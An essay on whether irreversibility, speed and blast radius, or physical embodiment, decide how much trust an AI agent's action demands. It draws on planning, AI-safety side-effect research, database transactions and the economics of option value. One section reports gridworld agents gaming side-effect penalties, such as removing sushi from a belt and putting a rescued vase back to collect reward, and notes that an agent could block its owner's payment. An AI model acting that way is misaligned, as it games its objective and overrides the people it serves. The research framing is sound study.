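# Irreversibility or physical embodiment: what decides how much trust an AI action demands

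## Two answers to the question of which AI actions need the most trust

Anyone who puts an artificial intelligence (AI) system to work has to decide which actions it may take by itself and which a person should check first. A warehouse robot is a heavy machine moving among people, but if it carries a box to the wrong shelf, a worker can fix the mistake in a minute. When a software agent in an accounts department wires a supplier's payment to the wrong bank account, it only sends a short message over a network, but the money may be gone before anybody notices.

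The pair is hand-picked, and it would be easy to pick another that suggests the opposite, such as a robot that drops the box on somebody's foot and a software agent that saves a report in the wrong folder. So the example shows that knowing whether an action is physical or digital is not enough to tell how much a mistake would matter, but it does not show that physical mistakes are mild.

### Agents, tool calls and bodies

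An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, whereas a chatbot only answers. In most current agents, a language model (a model trained to produce text) chooses the next step and ordinary software executes it. The model acts through tool calls, which are single requests to outside software, for example to send an email or delete a file. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, distinguish agents from chatbots by their use of tools, since tools such as file writes and code commits can change the state of the world. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a filter that checks each tool call before it runs, gives the example of a single call that deletes a whole filesystem. It argues that people now have to trust the individual action more than the agent. That seems right, because the same agent may read a calendar in one step and pay an invoice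 in the next, and people would want more assurance for the payment.

The arrangement also works with a robot. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an embodied agent as a model that makes the decisions, a "harness" of software that gives the model tools and memory, and a body. The model and harness alone make up what the paper calls a general agent, such as a coding assistant. In a robot, a tool turns the model's output into commands for the machine.

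Until recently, language models mostly planned a robot's work and left the movement to other programs. Dong and colleagues date the change to 2026, when evaluations showed two general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5, issuing low-level commands to robots directly. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that OpenAI's launch videos showed Astra formatting legal documents and finding its way around a Texas government website. The following week, an OpenAI employee connected the model to a cheap robot arm and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge. By November, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), language models held the first two places in an index of robot-control ability, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. People can therefore no longer predict which sort of action an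 AI will take from the kind of AI it is.

The medium of an action is digital if the action works through software and networks, and physical if it works by moving matter. Embodiment is an AI system's direct control of a body or machine that moves matter, such as a robot arm or a vehicle. Dong and colleagues instead use the word for the hardware itself, including simulated bodies. A simulated robot moves no matter, so it has no embodiment under the first definition.

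Digital and physical actions differ in how their effects come about. When an agent orders a pallet of paint, it outputs a message, and other people decide to act on it. When a robot lifts the pallet, the AI's output itself becomes motion. The difference can't be whether matter is involved, because every digital action has a physical basis. Saving a file alters the state of a storage device, and an email travels as pulses of current and light. Digital actions also often lead to physical events, as when a driver delivers the paint the agent ordered.

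Some actions are hard to classify as digital or physical. A tool call that opens a valve at a water plant counts as physical, even though the agent has nothing most people would call a body, because the message moves the valve without anyone making a decision in between. Whether the harm is physical is a separate question. An agent that enters the wrong dose in a hospital record has acted digitally, even though the patient suffers physically.

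### The two answers

One answer is that an AI must be more trustworthy to act physically than to act digitally, because machines can immediately injure people and break objects. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *Embodied AI*, where they write that embodied systems "can more easily cause immediate physical damage" than purely virtual ones. Their claim describes a tendency, so a digital act could still be more dangerous than most physical ones. A defender of this view can accept such exceptions and still hold that whether an action is physical is a good guide to how much caution it needs.

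The rival answer is that the trust an action demands depends mainly on its irreversibility, speed and blast radius, and that whether it is digital or physical matters little in itself. An action is irreversible, roughly, if nobody available can repair its effects with acceptable effort and expense. Speed is how soon a mistake takes effect, and blast radius is how many people, systems or records one wrong action can reach. On this view, an action that scores high on these deserves more caution than one that scores low, whether it happens in a database or on a factory floor.

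People who design controls for software agents tend to give the second answer. Hsu and colleagues sort the actions of financial agents into twelve classes and call reversibility the organizing variable. They count writing an internal case note as reversible and releasing a wire transfer as irreversible. They conclude that, judged by their actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click. They acknowledge that access to sensitive data can change that ranking. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they do if wrong. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) combines blast radius and reversibility into a single score that determines whether a server repair runs at once or waits for a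 person. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses five criteria to determine how much autonomy a software-security action may have: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and exposure to adversaries.

None of these schemes includes whether an action is physical as a criterion. This supports the second answer less than it seems to, because their examples come from software, where nearly all actions are digital, so their designers had little reason to include it.

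Users may already think in a similar way. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students' trust in a general-purpose agent they worked with varied with the task, particularly with whether they could reverse the result and whether outsiders would see it. The study had twenty participants, and it measured what people feel comfortable delegating, which may differ from what they ought to delegate.

Both answers have to account for severity, meaning how much harm a wrong action does, whether or not anyone can undo it. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a five-level scale of reversibility for tool calls, but they say that reversibility complements severity rather than replacing it, since an action that someone can later undo may still do serious harm in the meantime. Nobody doubts that a robot able to crush a hand needs more watching than a program that renames photographs. People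 disagree about whether it matters that the action is physical or digital once we know how bad a mistake would be, how far and how fast it would spread, and whether anyone could reverse it.

### A threshold for acting without review

Trust demanded is how confident one must be that an AI will act rightly before letting it take an action without prior review. A short calculation puts a number on it. Suppose an action gains B when it is right and loses L when it is wrong, and let p be the chance of error. Leaving the action undone gains and loses nothing. Acting without review is then worth, on average,

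(1 − p) × B − p × L

and this is above zero only while

p < B / (B + L).

If an action gains 10 when right and loses 30 when wrong, acting without review is worthwhile only when the chance of error is below 10/40, or 25%. If the loss is 990 instead, the threshold falls to 10/1,000, or 1%. The first action therefore requires more than 75% confidence that the AI will act rightly, and the second more than 99%. When the loss is much larger than the gain, the threshold is close to the gain divided by the loss (B/L), so doubling the loss roughly halves the acceptable error rate.

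The loss from the misdirected payment could be either figure. If the bank can pull the money back, the loss is a fee and some staff time, say 30. If a stranger has already emptied the account, the loss is nearly the whole sum, say 990. The agent's tool call and the benefit of a correct payment are the same in both cases. Only the prospect of recovering the money differs, and that moves the threshold from 25% to 1%.

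The formula compares acting with doing nothing, but usually someone could also check the action first. Suppose a check catches every error and reduces the net benefit by c. Skipping it is then better only while the expected loss from errors, p × L, is smaller than c, so the chance of error must also be below c/L. If c is 1, that limit is about 3% for the action that can lose 30 and about 0.1% for the action that can lose 990. B/(B + L) is therefore the highest chance of error one could reasonably accept without review, because above it acting does worse than doing nothing. Even below it, a competent reviewer may be worth having if c is small. Real reviewers miss some errors, which makes the check less valuable than this calculation suggests.

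A stricter threshold also takes more evidence to meet. If errors occur independently and at a constant rate, 11 faultless trials rule out an error rate of 25% or more with 95% confidence, while ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes about 300. The whole calculation also requires measuring gains and losses in a common unit, which is simple for payments but contentious for injuries.

### Cost of error and chance of error

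An action can call for more caution because it raises L, the loss from an error, or because it raises p, the chance of one. Raising L lowers the threshold, which in the terms above means the action demands more trust. Raising p leaves the threshold and the trust demanded unchanged, but makes a particular AI less likely to stay under the threshold and so to have earned that trust.

Robots illustrate the difference because they often have a high chance of error even when a mistake would do little harm. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports how well language models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, such as carrying a box from a table to a particular shelf. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across all the tasks. Its 39% failure rate exceeds even the 25% threshold for the action that loses only 30.

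Success rates on real robots vary widely. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports an average success rate of 41.2%. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in assembly order. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. An error rate of 4% is below the 25% threshold but above the 1% threshold. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 4% figure is.

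These rates are only stand-ins for p, the chance of the particular mistake that causes the loss L. A failed episode is often harmless, as when a dish never reaches the dishwasher and the robot has to try again. A robot could fail most of its tasks and almost never hurt anyone, or complete nearly all of them and knock someone over in the process.

Physical actions also have no single chance of error, because it depends on the combination of model, machine, task and how the model connects to the machine. In the Artificial Analysis test, every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but only five dishes ended up in the rack in 90 attempts. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested models older than GPT-6 Astra, which mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when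 they supervised a controller trained for that robot.

An argument for the physical line can therefore rest on either the chance of an error or the harm it would do. The claim that robots can injure people is about harm, while the claim that models are clumsier with robots than with software is about chance. Claims about chance can go out of date quickly. On XDOF's 16 tasks, the average success rate was 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra and 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Practice and better models make errors less likely, whereas a cap on the size of a payment, or a slower and lighter robot arm, reduces the harm an error can do. A more capable model may send fewer payments to the wrong account, but the loss from each one that can't be recalled is just as large.

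## What makes an action irreversible

The rough definition of an irreversible action, one whose effects nobody available can repair with acceptable effort and expense, is too loose for hard cases. For example, if a bank refunds a misdirected payment out of its own funds, the customer has lost nothing, but the stranger who received the payment still has the money. Researchers in automated planning, AI safety and databases have each developed more exact definitions, which differ on what must be restored for an action to count as undone.

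### Getting back to the earlier state

Automated planning is the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. In *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008) instead look for sequences that return an agent to the state it was in just before it acted. Where no such sequence exists, they call what the agent did a committed choice. Their *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring* gives the example of a shopping agent that takes the wrong, more expensive milk from the shelf. It can swap the carton for the right one if it notices in time, but if it notices only at the till, it can't pay, and the rest of its shopping plan is useless.

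Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, give a formal definition for STRIPS, a simple planning language. A state s is the set of facts that are true. An action a has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, a set of facts it makes true, add(a), and a set it makes false, del(a). Taking the action in state s gives the new state

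a[s] = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is the old facts, minus the deleted ones, plus the added ones. The action is uniformly reversible over a set of states S if there is one fixed sequence of actions π such that, for every state s in S where a is possible, π is possible afterwards and

π[a[s]] = s.

The sequence π is called a reverse plan.

Faber and colleagues illustrate their notation with a world that has one fact and two actions. Suppose the fact is that an alarm is on. An agent can switch the alarm off only when it is on, but can take the "switch on" action at any time, even if the alarm is already on. Switching off is uniformly reversible, because the alarm must have been on before and switching it on again restores that state. Switching on is not uniformly reversible, because undoing it means switching the alarm off if it was off before, but doing nothing if it was already on. The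 alarm is on afterwards in both cases, so no single plan works for both.

Sometimes an action can be undone, but the agent doesn't know what to restore. This happens when a software agent writes "approved" into a database field without looking at what was there. Eiter, Erdem and Faber's *On Reversing Actions* distinguishes reversal from ordinary planning on the grounds that the agent generally doesn't know the state it has to get back to. Recording the old value first solves the problem. Reversibility can therefore depend on what somebody did before the action, and adding it sometimes takes very little effort.

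Whether an action is irreversible also depends on which other actions are possible. *Plan Reversals* introduces its formalism with an example in which putting a puppy in water makes it wet, and drying it with a towel makes it dry, provided it isn't in the water. The model has no action for taking the puppy out, so putting it in is irreversible within the model. Agents have the same kind of gap. An agent with a tool for deleting files and none for restoring them can't undo a deletion, even if an administrator could restore the files from a backup.

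An action can be unpredictable and still reversible. In another example from the same paper, an agent throws a block, which may land anywhere. The throw is still reversible because the agent can pick the block up wherever it lands and carry it back. Uncertainty becomes a problem when it also affects the agent's ability to undo the action.

In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) separate actions that an agent may be able to reverse from actions that it can certainly reverse, and they assign a cost to reversal. Their example is a shopping agent for which every step costs 1, except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart costs at most 1 to undo. To undo an order that hasn't shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item again and puts it back in the cart, for a total of 3. If the item has shipped,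 the agent must return it instead of cancelling, and the total is 12. The cost can exceed even 12, because the item may sell out as the agent tries to put it back in the cart, and then the agent must search again. If it keeps trying, it will eventually succeed, but the total cost can't be known in advance. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an action may need a person's approval if the cost of reversing it has no acceptable upper limit.

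They then classified 1,871 actions from a set of planning benchmarks. Their tests found a possible way back for 900, showed 158 to be irreversible and left 813 undecided. Of the 900, 383 had a guaranteed way back with a limit on its cost, and 506 had a guaranteed way back with no such limit. All but two of those 506 come from a single benchmark domain, so the proportions are weak evidence about actions in general. But the results show that labeling actions only as reversible or irreversible groups very different actions together.

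Few shoppers would care about the last two steps the agent takes to undo the purchase, because someone who returns a coat wants a refund, not the coat back in the cart. Those steps are required because, under the planning definition, an action is undone only when every fact in the model is as it was before.

### Measuring how much is lost

An exact test of reversibility is also too strict a rule for making a learning agent cautious, because it can rule out actions that a task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind paper, studies reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as they can. Suppose such an agent is rewarded for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward doesn't account for the vase, the agent will walk through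 it. A ban on irreversible actions would save the vase, but it would also stop an agent from making an omelette, since that requires breaking eggs.

So Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward instead. At each step the agent receives

r − β × d(s; s′),

where r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets how much the departure matters. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the agent saves by walking through the vase, but doesn't outweigh the reward for the omelette.

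The measure d builds on reachability. R(x; y) is how well the agent can get from state x to state y if it tries its best. In the simplest version it is the probability of ever arriving, so it is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it can't. (In another version, a longer journey lowers the score.) The obvious penalty on irreversibility is then

d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′),

which is 0 if the agent can get back to the baseline and 1 if it can't. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't get back, and the penalty is 1. If it breaks nine more, the penalty is still 1. Such an agent has a reason to spare the first vase and none to spare the rest.

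Relative reachability, their alternative, looks at every state x in the set S of all possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

In words, take each possible state of the world, work out how much harder it is to reach from here than it would have been from the baseline, count it as zero if it has become easier, and average the results. The penalty now measures how many possibilities the agent has closed off. (Economists call the worth of keeping possibilities open option value.)

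Suppose there are ten vases, each either intact or broken, and nothing else matters. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. While all ten vases are intact, the agent can reach every state, since it can break any combination of them. Once it has broken one, it can reach only the 512 states in which that vase is broken, so the penalty is 0.5. With two broken the penalty is 0.75, and with all ten broken it is about 0.999. Breaking ten vases is now penalized more than breaking one, but only about twice as much, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. The formula weights every state equally, although people don't value vases that way. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people care about being able to reach them, perhaps with weights that the agent learns from human feedback.

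They tested the measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds of squares. In one, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside. Agents with the simple penalty took the short route, whatever baseline they used, while agents with relative reachability took the longer one. The simple penalty failed because it counts a push as reversible only if the agent can restore exactly the same state, which is too much to require, as with the coat. The agent can push the box back from the side, but it is then standing on the other side of the box, so the penalty treats both pushes as irreversible.

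### Whose irreversible change is it?

A penalty also needs a baseline, and a poor choice of baseline can make an agent interfere. In another of the gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it, which is irreversible. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized when the person eats the sushi, even though the agent played no part in it. The agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, and agents that combined relative reachability with this baseline did so.

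Agents with the simple penalty left the sushi alone in this experiment, but only because the penalty didn't affect their choices. They couldn't return to the starting state whatever they did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. In another version of the belt test, described by the Future of Life Institute, an agent penalized for losing reversibility did take the dish away. The same danger applies in an office, where an agent that tries to minimize irreversible change, whoever causes it, has a reason to block a payment its owner wants to make or stop a colleague from clearing out old files.

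One fix is to compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never done anything. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline failed in a third gridworld, where the belt carries a vase towards a fall and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it counts as a departure from the baseline. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

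Krakovna and colleagues' solution is to compare the current state with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. To catch delayed effects, they also project both situations forward. Otherwise an agent could put a vase on the belt and incur no penalty, because the vase is still whole. With this baseline, relative reachability passed the box, sushi and vase tests. A later method, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, also avoided side effects in gridworlds better than a penalty on irreversible actions did.

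These are toy worlds, and the exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which is impossible in much larger worlds. "Doing nothing" isn't always a sensible comparison either. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Still, the belt tests illustrate that the irreversible effects that matter for trusting an agent are the ones its action adds to what would have happened anyway, a distinction the planning definition leaves out.

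### Real actions and compensation

Database engineers had to deal with irreversibility because computers crash halfway through jobs. A bank transfer takes money from one account and adds it to another, and a crash between the two steps would make the money vanish. Engineers addressed this by grouping actions into a transaction, in which either every action takes effect or none does. If something fails, the system undoes what it has done so far.

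In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) sorts actions by what a system must do when a transaction fails. It can ignore unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file. It can and must undo protected actions, such as ordinary database updates. Real actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or the wings of an airplane, cannot be undone.

Gray also counts committing a transaction as a real action, although it involves nothing more physical than writing a record. Committing is the moment at which the system marks the transaction as final. It is final because others may now rely on the result. If a second transaction reads what the first one wrote and then commits, undoing the first would mean undoing the second, which has already committed. For this reason, a system hides a transaction's results from other transactions until that transaction commits.

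The system keeps a log of the old and new values of everything it changes so that it can undo protected actions. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unrolled on his way into the Labyrinth. Theseus could undo his entry by following the string back, but he could not undo killing the Minotaur.

After a transaction commits, the only remedy is another transaction. A company that has underpaid somebody makes a second payment for the difference and doesn't erase the first. Gray calls this a compensating transaction, and points out that bookkeepers have long worked this way, adding a correcting entry and never altering the books. Restoration brings back the state that existed before the action, whereas compensation is a further action that makes good an effect without bringing that state back. Whatever harm or change remains afterwards is the residue. For the underpaid worker, the residue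 is a second line on the payslip and perhaps a week short of money.

Compensation becomes unavoidable when a job is long or involves several organizations. Gray's example is a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel. Each booking is a finished transaction for the company that took it, so if the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent has to cancel the bookings one by one. Gray suggests that where no automatic remedy exists, the compensating step might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

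Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, gave this arrangement its name. Very long transactions hold on to parts of a database and delay other users, so the paper proposes splitting them into sequences of shorter transactions, called sagas. The system guarantees that either all of a saga's transactions finish or compensating transactions amend what it has done so far. But others can see the intermediate results. According to arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a guide for software architects, a compensated saga still leaves behind audit records and whatever others have already observed.

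### Why the irreversible step comes last

In Gray's design, when a program requests a real action, the system writes the request in the log and carries it out only when the transaction commits, after everything else has succeeded. A cash machine built this way checks and debits the account before paying out.

A saga, as arc42 describes it, begins with steps that a further step can compensate for, followed by a pivot and then steps that the system can repeat until they succeed. Once the pivot has happened, the saga cannot be reversed and must run to the end.

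Suppose an agent is arranging a trip to a concert. It needs a non-refundable ticket for 200 and two bookings, a flight and a hotel, that it can cancel for free. Each booking has a 10% chance of failing. If the agent buys the ticket first, there is a 19% chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) that at least one booking fails and the ticket is wasted, an expected loss of 38. If it buys the ticket last, a failed booking costs nothing, and if the concert has sold out, the agent cancels the flight and the hotel.

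Planning research supports the same order. Faber and colleagues note that an irreversible action may lead to a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, whereas reversible actions are safe to take while the agent is still exploring. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study agents whose users change their instructions mid-task, and they recommend scheduling irreversible steps late. They argue that a better planner is no substitute for this, because no planner can unsend an email that has already arrived.

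Putting the irreversible step last protects only against the failure of other steps. If the agent buys a ticket for the wrong night, buying it last helps only by giving somebody more time to notice the mistake. An agent with two irreversible steps also has to take one of them first, and sometimes the other will fail when the first can't be undone.

A sequence of actions is hard to undo if any step in it is. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a filter for agents' tool calls. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1 for how fully a later step could undo it, and the whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. One irreversible step brings the sequence's score to 0, which seems right. But if ten bookings each score 0.9 because each has a cancellation fee, the sequence also scores 0.9, although cancelling all ten would cost ten fees.

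### Four questions inside one word

When people call an action irreversible, they may be answering any of four questions.

Whether an action counts as irreversible depends partly on whether people want the earlier state back or only want the harm gone. Either can happen without the other. An underpaid worker may be fully satisfied even though nobody has restored the earlier state, and restoring a state perfectly can still leave harm behind.

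Whether an action is reversible also depends on who can undo it. The shopping agent can empty its own cart, but only the shop can accept a return, and it may refuse. Whoever can undo the action must also be available, which is why the definition includes that condition. An administrator who could restore a file can't help if nobody can reach her before Monday.

Canonaco and colleagues leave open what budget is acceptable for reversing an action, and it clearly varies with the stakes. A return that costs 12 is reasonable for a laptop but absurd for a pencil. The acceptable budget also depends on who judges it. A company may accept a month of paperwork to correct a customer's record, while the customer who has to do the paperwork doesn't.

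The last factor is the recovery window, the time after an action during which someone can still undo it. In the shopping example, undoing the purchase costs 3 until the parcel ships and 12 afterwards. A window is useful only if somebody notices the mistake before it closes. If a company keeps backups for thirty days and nobody notices a deleted file is missing for forty, the deletion can no longer be undone.

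More precisely, an action is irreversible if nobody available can undo or make up for its relevant effects with acceptable effort and expense. Deciding what is "relevant" and "acceptable" takes judgment, and many actions fall between reversible and irreversible. This is why schemes for agents' tools, such as Waghmare and Sufi's five-level scale, have intermediate levels.

A household robot knocks an inherited teapot off a shelf and breaks it, and the owner's insurer finds an identical one, made in the same factory in the same year. If a planner's model contains only the fact that a teapot stands on the shelf, the replacement undoes the mistake. If the model also contains the fact that the owner's grandmother used this particular pot, no sequence of actions can restore the original state. A café that broke the same pot would lose only its price. For the owner, the replacement is compensation,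 and most of the loss remains as residue. A restorer might do better by gluing the original together, but the recovery window closes once the pieces are thrown away.

The second case is an agent that checks expense claims. It emails forty people in a department that a named colleague has faked receipts, then finds an hour later that it misread a currency and sends a retraction. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. That is fair for an email that gives the wrong meeting room, but here the harm lies in what forty people think of their colleague, which the agent can't change directly. Its retraction will persuade some of them, others may never open it, and a few may keep a vague doubt. The mail administrator could perhaps delete the accusation from the inboxes of people who haven't read it, so each recipient has a separate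 recovery window, which closes when they open the message. Both emails use the same tool call, so a label attached to the email tool would be the same for both.

In the third case, an agent overwrites a price list with wrong figures. Twenty minutes later, somebody easily restores the exact original from a backup. By the planning definition, applied to the contents of the file, this is a perfect reversal. But during those twenty minutes, a salesperson quoted one of the wrong prices to a customer, who accepted. Database systems prevent this by hiding a transaction's results until it commits, but an ordinary shared folder has no such protection. The backup may be available for weeks, but restoring it could undo all the harm only until the salesperson sent the quote. To know whether restoring the file was enough, the company has to find out who opened the list in the meantime and what they did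 with it.

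## Why an irreversible action demands more trust, and when it does not

An irreversible mistake does more harm than one somebody can repair, and that alone lowers the acceptable chance of error. Economists add that whoever takes an irreversible action gives up the chance to decide later, when they may know more. This is a reason for caution even when the action looks worth taking on average.

### The value of waiting

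Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, made this argument about the use of land. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, retells their example, in which an authority must either keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cut logging. The authority doesn't yet know how much future visitors will value the forest. If it keeps the forest and finds that few people care, it can still log, but it can't put the forest back if it logs and then finds that many people would have cared. Arrow and Fisher conclude that it is worth giving something up to wait for the missing information.

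The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) credits the idea jointly to Arrow and Fisher and to Henry, who also published in 1974. It uses the term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information that a delay brings.

The argument has three premises, which Sunstein quotes from a later paper by Fisher. The costs and benefits are uncertain, the decision-maker can expect to learn more over time, and at least one of the choices is irreversible. If all three hold, the reversible choice has an extra value that a simple comparison of averages leaves out.

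Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers finds one that nobody seems to use. Deleting it gains 10 with probability 0.8. With probability 0.2, some team still needs the data, and the company loses 30. Deleting the server now is worth, on average,

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

That is better than doing nothing. But the agent could also ask every team, wait a week for the answers at a cost of 1, and delete the server only if nobody needs it. This is worth

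0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

Now suppose the agent can get the same gain by switching the server off. If a team turns out to need it, the agent can switch it back on for 2, and the team suffers no harm in the meantime. Switching it off now is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6.

Although the odds are the same, the agent should ask before deleting the server but needn't ask before switching it off. This doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the calculation compares only averages.

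Deleting servers demands much more trust than switching them off. Since asking costs 1, the company lets the agent delete servers without asking only if its chance of error is below 1/30, but lets it switch them off without asking if that chance is below 1/2.

There are two ways to measure the value of waiting. The first is the value of the answers, which is 6, because waiting a week and then deleting the server without them would be worth only 1. The second is the advantage of waiting and learning over deleting at once, which is 5. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the first kind, the value of learning for someone who has postponed acting, while the option value used in investment theory is a net figure like the second. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applies the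 same reasoning to firms, which should make an irreversible investment only when delay would cost more than the information is worth. Likewise, the agent should delete the server at once only if waiting a week costs more than 6.

If an action can be undone without loss, there is no reason to wait. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* shows that uncertainty does not affect when a firm should invest if it can fully reverse the investment. In the example, if the agent could switch the server back on at no loss, asking first would waste 1 whatever the odds.

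The figure of 7.6 is correct only if a wrong switch-off does no harm before the agent corrects it. If the team loses work worth more than 3 in that time, asking first becomes the better policy again, even though the agent can still restore the server perfectly.

The premises apply equally to a forest and a server. Whether an action is physical or digital can affect how often the premises hold, or how much someone could lose, but it isn't one of them.

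### When there is nothing left to learn

The OECD notes that adjusting a cost-benefit calculation for uncertainty and irreversibility makes sense only if there is an opportunity to learn more, which is the second premise. If no team ever answers the agent's question, the company has paid 1 and the odds haven't changed. Deleting the server is still irreversible, but that is no reason to delay it.

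An approval gate makes an agent stop and get a person's consent. This delay, too, is useful only if the person knows something the agent doesn't or is better at judging what they both know. A manager who reads the agent's own summary and approves the action two seconds later adds little.

The reviewer doesn't have to be very good, though. Suppose a review costs 1, catches a share q of the wrong deletions and never blocks a right one. The review policy is then worth

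0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 × (1 − q) − 1 = 1 + 6q,

which beats the 2 from deleting at once if q is above 1/6. So a reviewer who misses four errors out of five is still worth having here. With a smaller loss or a more reliable agent, the reviewer would have to catch more.

Sometimes the only way to learn is to take the irreversible action. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier finds that the argument for holding back can fail in such cases, and uses the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. A company whose agent has drafted a price announcement is in a similar position if sending it is the only way to learn how customers will react. The company learns nothing by waiting, although it might learn something by sending the announcement to fifty customers first.

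### Yes-or-no choices and choices of degree

The prospect of better information can make people commit themselves less now, which economists call the irreversibility effect. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) examines when this happens, using models in which a person decides, learns something and then decides again.

For an all-or-nothing choice, Epstein proves that the prospect of better information never makes committing now more attractive relative to waiting. Better information never lowers the value of waiting and may raise it, while the value of committing stays the same because someone who has committed can't act on what they learn later. So if waiting was already the best choice, it remains the best when better information is on the way. The result, which Epstein calls trivial, applies to many of the decisions that matter for AI agents, because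 they are all-or-nothing, such as whether to delete a server. Waiting isn't always best, though, because the losses from delay may outweigh the benefit.

Choices about how much to do are less predictable. In one of Epstein's models, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways. The planner can pave more later but can never turn a highway back into a farm. The effect holds here, and the more the planner will learn before the second decision, the less land they should pave now.

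In another model, a person divides their wealth between three periods. Spending is irreversible, because money spent now can't be saved or invested later. A person who will soon know more about investment returns has a reason to save more now, so that they have money to invest when they find out. They also have a reason to save less, because they will invest more wisely and so need to worry less about the future. Which reason is stronger depends on how averse to risk they are, which Epstein measures with a number α. Better information leads them to save more if α is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

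Suppose someone has 100 to spend over three years. Savings from the first year earn no interest, and whatever they invest in the second year is equally likely to quadruple or shrink to a quarter. By Epstein's formulas, a person with an α of 0.5 saves 71.9 in the first year if they must invest without knowing the outcome, and 73.8 if they will learn it before they invest. A person with an α of 2 saves 71.1 in the first case and 70.3 in the second. The person with an α of 2 therefore spends slightly more in the first year when better information is coming, which is the opposite of the irreversibility effect.

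Later work has partly restored support for the effect. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognized, but confirms that it fails when people are reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, work out when economic theory justifies the precautionary principle, the idea that authorities should take precautions before the science is settled.

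The case for waiting is strongest for yes-or-no actions. Expecting much better monitoring next year doesn't necessarily mean a company should give its purchasing agent a smaller budget this year, even if the agent can't get back what it spends.

### When doing nothing is the irreversible choice

In the forest example, waiting is safe because the trees stay where they are. Other situations get worse while people wait. Suppose an agent monitors the smoke sensors in a warehouse at night and judges one reading 90% likely to be a fault. A false alarm does 5 units of harm, because the night shift has to stand outside for a while. Failing to raise the alarm in a real fire does 1,000. The expected harm is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 from raising the alarm and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 from staying silent. (Both figures leave out the harm a real fire does even with an alarm.) If the agent waits for the night manager to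 answer the phone, the building may burn in the meantime.

The premises from the forest example all hold here, but they favor acting, because the agent can call off a false alarm but nobody can restore burned stock. The extra value belongs to whichever choice keeps more possibilities open, which is sometimes to act.

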